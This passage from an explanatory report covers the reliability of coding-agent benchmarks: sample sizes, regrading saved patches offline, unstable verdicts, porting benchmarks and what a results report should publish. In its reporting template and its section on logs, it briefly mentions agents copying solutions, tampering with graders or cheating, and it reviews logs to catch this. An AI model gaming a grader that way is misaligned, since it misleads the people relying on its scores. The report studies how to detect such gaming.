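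Small gaps are expensive to detect. Under these assumptions, detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,600 tasks with five runs each, or 8,000 runs per system. Dan and colleagues report costs of $2.30 to $3 per task on SWE-Bench Pro V2. At $3 a run, the comparison would cost $24,000 per system.

Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at a much smaller number. They calculate that nine runs per system on SWE-bench Verified are enough to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 runs a one-point improvement. But their calculation includes only random variation between runs on the same tasks, so it can only show whether one system is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks. To claim that it is better at fixing bugs in general, a team would also need more tasks.

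Standard sample-size calculators can also mislead. Kotawala tested five formulas and tools on a comparison that needed 1,028 tasks. With three of them, a user who started from the result for two separate groups and applied a common correction for pairing would get an answer of 515.

A small pilot with several runs per task gives estimates of D and R that can replace the guesses in the table. If the smallest gap that matters is well below what the team can detect within its budget, the team would do better to choose between the systems on cost or speed.

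## What must be published so that others can check a result?

The statistics in the previous section do not account for wrong verdicts. A reader who doubts a score can run the agents again or regrade their saved patches. New runs are expensive, and the score may differ only by chance. Regrading is cheaper and easier to interpret, because the same patch should get the same verdict every time.

### Does the same patch get the same verdict?

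Ding, Tong and colleagues tested this in two studies (*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, October 2026). They preregistered both, meaning that they fixed their methods and decision rules before collecting the main data.

The first study examined offline grading. Evaluators may cut off the grader's network access so that changes in online packages don't affect results, but a correct patch can then fail because a package is unavailable. Ding and colleagues took patches that SWE-Bench Pro's original grader had accepted and graded each one three times with the grader's offline option and three times with the packages it would normally download.

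None of the 281 patches that could be evaluated went from passing to failing. But the two setups were identical for the 222 patches written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, so only the 59 Go patches tested the option.

None of the 59 patches was rejected, but the true rejection rate could still plausibly be almost 5%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no rejections is (1 − r)⁵⁹, which is 5% when r is 4.95%. The study set out to test for a rate of 3%, and ruling that out by the same standard would take 99 such patches without a rejection.

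Even the 4.95% limit is optimistic, because the calculation treats the patches as independent although they come from only 25 tasks. Repeating the calculation with tasks instead of patches gives a limit of 11.3%. Another 13 Go patches could not be evaluated, and counting them all as rejections raises the limit for patches to 27%. The study also excluded a Go task on which the offline grader rejected the reference solution itself.

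An extension to 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive. On one task, the reference solution crashed in one of its three normal gradings, which the preregistered rules did not allow. The same crash caused both rejections found in the extension. Ding and colleagues suggest grading each reference solution several times beforehand and excluding tasks where it sometimes fails.

Storing packages in the container avoids some of these failures, but a correct patch may need packages that the reference solution doesn't. Lego-RL, a system for training coding agents, has a cache built from the reference solution's packages. Ding and colleagues reconstructed this cache for 11 Go tasks whose reference solutions change the project's dependencies. All 11 reference solutions passed with this cache, but the grader rejected 6 of 15 patches that had passed the official grading. On one task, patches from three models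 each used a version of a library that the cache lacked. All six rejected patches passed once the packages they needed were available.

The researchers chose tasks where this was likely to happen, so 6 of 15 doesn't estimate how common the problem is. But the result shows that a grader can pass the minimum check and still reject accepted work. Evaluators should therefore test an offline grader on accepted patches from several systems before adopting it.

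Some verdicts also changed from fail to pass. Of 112 patches that had officially failed, nine passed every time they were graded in the main part of the first study. Ding and colleagues did not determine why.

### Why a stable ranking can hide unstable verdicts

In the second study, Ding and colleagues tested whether regrading would change the conclusions of a finished experiment. They selected 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent and compares the versions on SWE-bench Verified. Each evaluation covered one agent version's patch for one task. They graded each patch three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core.

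The conclusions held, with the same agent version coming first and the full system still beating its two simplified variants. With four cores, only two patches got mixed verdicts. But for 23 patches (1.2%), all six new verdicts differed from the archived one.

| Patches | Why the verdict differed from the archive |
|---|---|
| 7 | The benchmark's maintainers had revised the list of required tests |
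| 9 | The tests fetch a web page, and the new gradings were offline |
| 7 | Unknown |

The last seven patches, all for one Django task, passed all 42 gradings on the original machine and failed all 42 on a second one. Newer builds of the container images also changed the majority verdict on 16 patches (0.8%). Eight of these always failed in the old containers and always passed in the new ones. The new containers had a different version of pytest, which may explain the change, but the study did not isolate the cause.

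The best agent version stayed in first place because its lead was large. It solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up solved 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to erase the lead. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, adjacent systems are typically one task apart. A change in 0.8% of the verdicts on its 500 tasks would affect four tasks, enough to reverse the order of many adjacent pairs if the changes favored the lower-ranked system.

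The full system also kept its lead partly by luck. Seven changed verdicts in the second-ranked variant's favor would have brought it level with the full system, and 23 verdicts did change, but none of them belonged to that variant.

The result covers only the archive's final conclusions. A self-improving system also uses verdicts to decide which versions to develop further, so one wrong early verdict could change which versions the search explores. Ding and colleagues kept the search history fixed, along with the scores of versions they did not regrade. Their patches also came from only three projects.

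### Does a ported benchmark give the same scores?

Moving a benchmark to another framework can change its grader, containers and instructions at once. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked such moves when they and other contributors ported more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor.

Developers who port a benchmark first check that the reference solutions pass, and document any that don't. Then they run the same agent, with the same model, tools, prompt and settings, on the original benchmark and on the port, normally three times each. The port passes if the two average scores agree within the margin set by their standard errors. If they don't, the developers look for the fault and repeat the comparison.

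SWE-Bench Pro's grader rejected reference patches that did not end with a line break. Some of the benchmark's JavaScript and TypeScript tasks did not finish reliably until the developers changed how the tests ran.

But this check is weak when the scores are noisy. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, a five-point gap could still count as agreement. To save money, the developers also compared some ports on only part of the benchmark, such as 50 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. They checked others against an earlier port instead of the original, so two small differences could add up.

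A port of a benchmark can pass these checks and still contain impossible tasks. In a port of GAIA2, a benchmark where agents work with simulated apps, the reference solutions passed on all 800 tasks, and the developers compared the port with the original on 100 of them. Reviewers later examined four of the tasks and found that the port never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every run on those tasks timed out, whatever the agent did.

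A more sensitive check of the grader is to give both versions the same saved patches and compare their verdicts one by one. Harbor's developers did something similar for SWT-Bench, where agents write tests that reproduce bugs. They sent the port's output to the original grader. Reusing saved patches removes the randomness of new agent runs, but it can't reveal differences in the instructions or time limits, so a port needs both kinds of check.

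### A model report

Published papers often leave out what readers need to check a result. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after they could not explain a ten-point difference between two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model. They rated how fully papers described their evaluations on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight reported what the model runs cost or gave a digest of its container image, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, so the 0.38 is a rough figure.

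A proposed reporting template, the "Harness Card", describes an agent's tools and environment but omits the harness version, the date of the experiments and the cost, according to *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026).

The report below is for an invented comparison in which a team tests whether a file of debugging advice helps its coding agent. The team runs the same model and harness on 400 tasks, once with the file and once without.

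| Outcome | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 268 | 292 |
| Finished but not solved | 104 | 82 |
| Time limit reached, not solved | 18 | 20 |
| Refused or blocked | 4 | 4 |
| No valid grade | 6 | 2 |
| **Planned runs** | **400** | **400** |

| Field | What the team publishes | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and grader version | Release number, exact version of the grading code, task list, digest of each container image | A revised test or package changed the verdicts |
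| System settings | Model version and provider, harness version, prompts, advice file, reasoning effort, sampling settings, dates | Something besides the advice differed |
| Limits and enforcement | Two hours, 8 GB of memory, four cores, no network, plus measurements from inside the containers | The machine did not apply the stated limits |
| Planned and valid runs | The outcome table and a list of all 800 runs | Missing runs favored one condition |
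| Rerun rule | One rerun after an outside fault, and the second result counts; 11 reruns without advice and 9 with it | One condition got extra chances |
| Uncertainty | Gain of 6.0 points, 95% interval 1.3 to 10.7 | The gain could be luck |
| Cost | $1,000 without advice and $1,150 with it, token counts, price list | The gain came from much higher spending |
| Integrity review | A judge read all 562 runs that passed the tests and flagged nine; people upheld two, which count as failures | Agents copied solutions or tampered with the grader |
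| Patches and logs | The patch that the grader received in each run, with the agent's and grader's logs | Wrong verdicts and unsuspected faults |

The interval comes from the 58 tasks solved only with the advice and the 34 solved only without it, with missing runs counted as failures. If all six missing runs without the advice had passed and both missing runs with it had failed, the gain would fall to 4.5 points and the interval would just include zero. The team can therefore say only that the advice probably helped.

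A published result must identify the exact versions of the benchmark, container and grader used, because their contents can change while their names stay the same. *UserSWE* (2026) stores fingerprints of the grading procedure and container image with each task's initial check. If either changes, the check no longer counts. Newer graders may also be unable to read old logs. When Ding and colleagues gave 6,006 archived logs to a recent version of SWE-bench's grader, it returned no usable verdicts because the logs lacked markers it requires. After they added the markers, every pass or fail verdict matched the older grader's.

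**Settings.** A report should give the model's reasoning effort, the harness version and the dates of the runs. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its default medium reasoning effort and warn that public leaderboards often use a much higher setting. Harness versions can differ even within one evaluation. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of agent products, used Codex version 0.111.0 with two models and version 0.80.0 with two others, for compatibility reasons. Dates help readers identify which model was tested when a provider changes it without renaming it.

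A configuration file shows the limits a team requested, which may differ from those the machine applied. *Sandman* (2026), a service that runs containers for training agents, checks the processor, memory, time and network settings from inside the grading container before each grading, and reports any setting it can't read as unverified.

The grader may need its own rule for retrying unreliable tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) allows a limited number of retries and reports how often a failure turns into a pass. The report must also identify which runs count toward the score. The public files from Shi and colleagues contain up to five runs per system and task, but the paper averages three, so anyone recalculating the scores needs to know which three.

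Published results should include cost, because runs with similar scores can cost very different amounts. Vats and Golev cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two harnesses. One used 257 million input tokens and scored 52.1%, while the other used 3.9 million and scored 57.8%. In the invented comparison, the advice raises the cost per solved task only from $3.73 to $3.94.

**Patches and logs.** The team should save exactly what the grader received. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed changes to test files before grading, so someone who regraded the original patches would be testing different code. Logs can also reveal unexpected faults. Kapoor and colleagues found by analysing logs that data had leaked into a customer service harness, and they had to discard its results after paying for the runs. Terminal-Bench collects logs of passing runs, which are enough to look for cheating,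 but readers also need logs of failed runs to find correct solutions that the grader rejected and infrastructure errors that weren't reported.

### Costs and objections

Regrading takes little compute. The 11,574 gradings in the main part of Ding and colleagues' second study took 69 hours of container time, or about 21 seconds each. For comparison, the 21,730 agent runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000. Storage is also manageable. Shi and colleagues published 793,698 runs in about 340 GB, and readers can download one benchmark at a time.

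Results on private tasks are harder to check, because publishing the tasks would expose them to future training. The owner can still publish one row per run, with a coded task name, the outcome and the cost. Readers could then check the arithmetic, the missing runs and the paired comparison, but not whether the verdicts are right. The owner could let an independent auditor check the verdicts by regrading a random sample of runs. If the owner published a cryptographic hash of every file before the audit, the auditor could confirm that the files had not changed.

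Ding and colleagues took a similar approach even though their material was already public. They released verdicts, task names and fingerprints but withheld patches and reference solutions, partly to keep solutions out of training data. Readers therefore can't reproduce every part of the analysis from the released files alone.

Publishing logs can reveal solutions even when the benchmark's answers are secret, because the log of a passing run contains a working answer. For SWE-bench tasks this adds little harm, since the developers' fixes are already on GitHub. For original tasks, it seems better to give logs to reviewers on request and publish them when the benchmark is retired, although fewer people can then look for errors while the scores are still in use.

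Companies may refuse to publish the code or prompts of a proprietary harness, but they can still give its version number, and an outside evaluator can record what it does. *AlphaEval* ran closed products from the command line and recorded their tool calls, outputs and timing. It describes the products' behavior as reproducible. That claim is too strong, because a company can withdraw an old version or change the model behind it. Outsiders then can't repeat the runs, though they can still check the verdicts if they have the patches and the grader.
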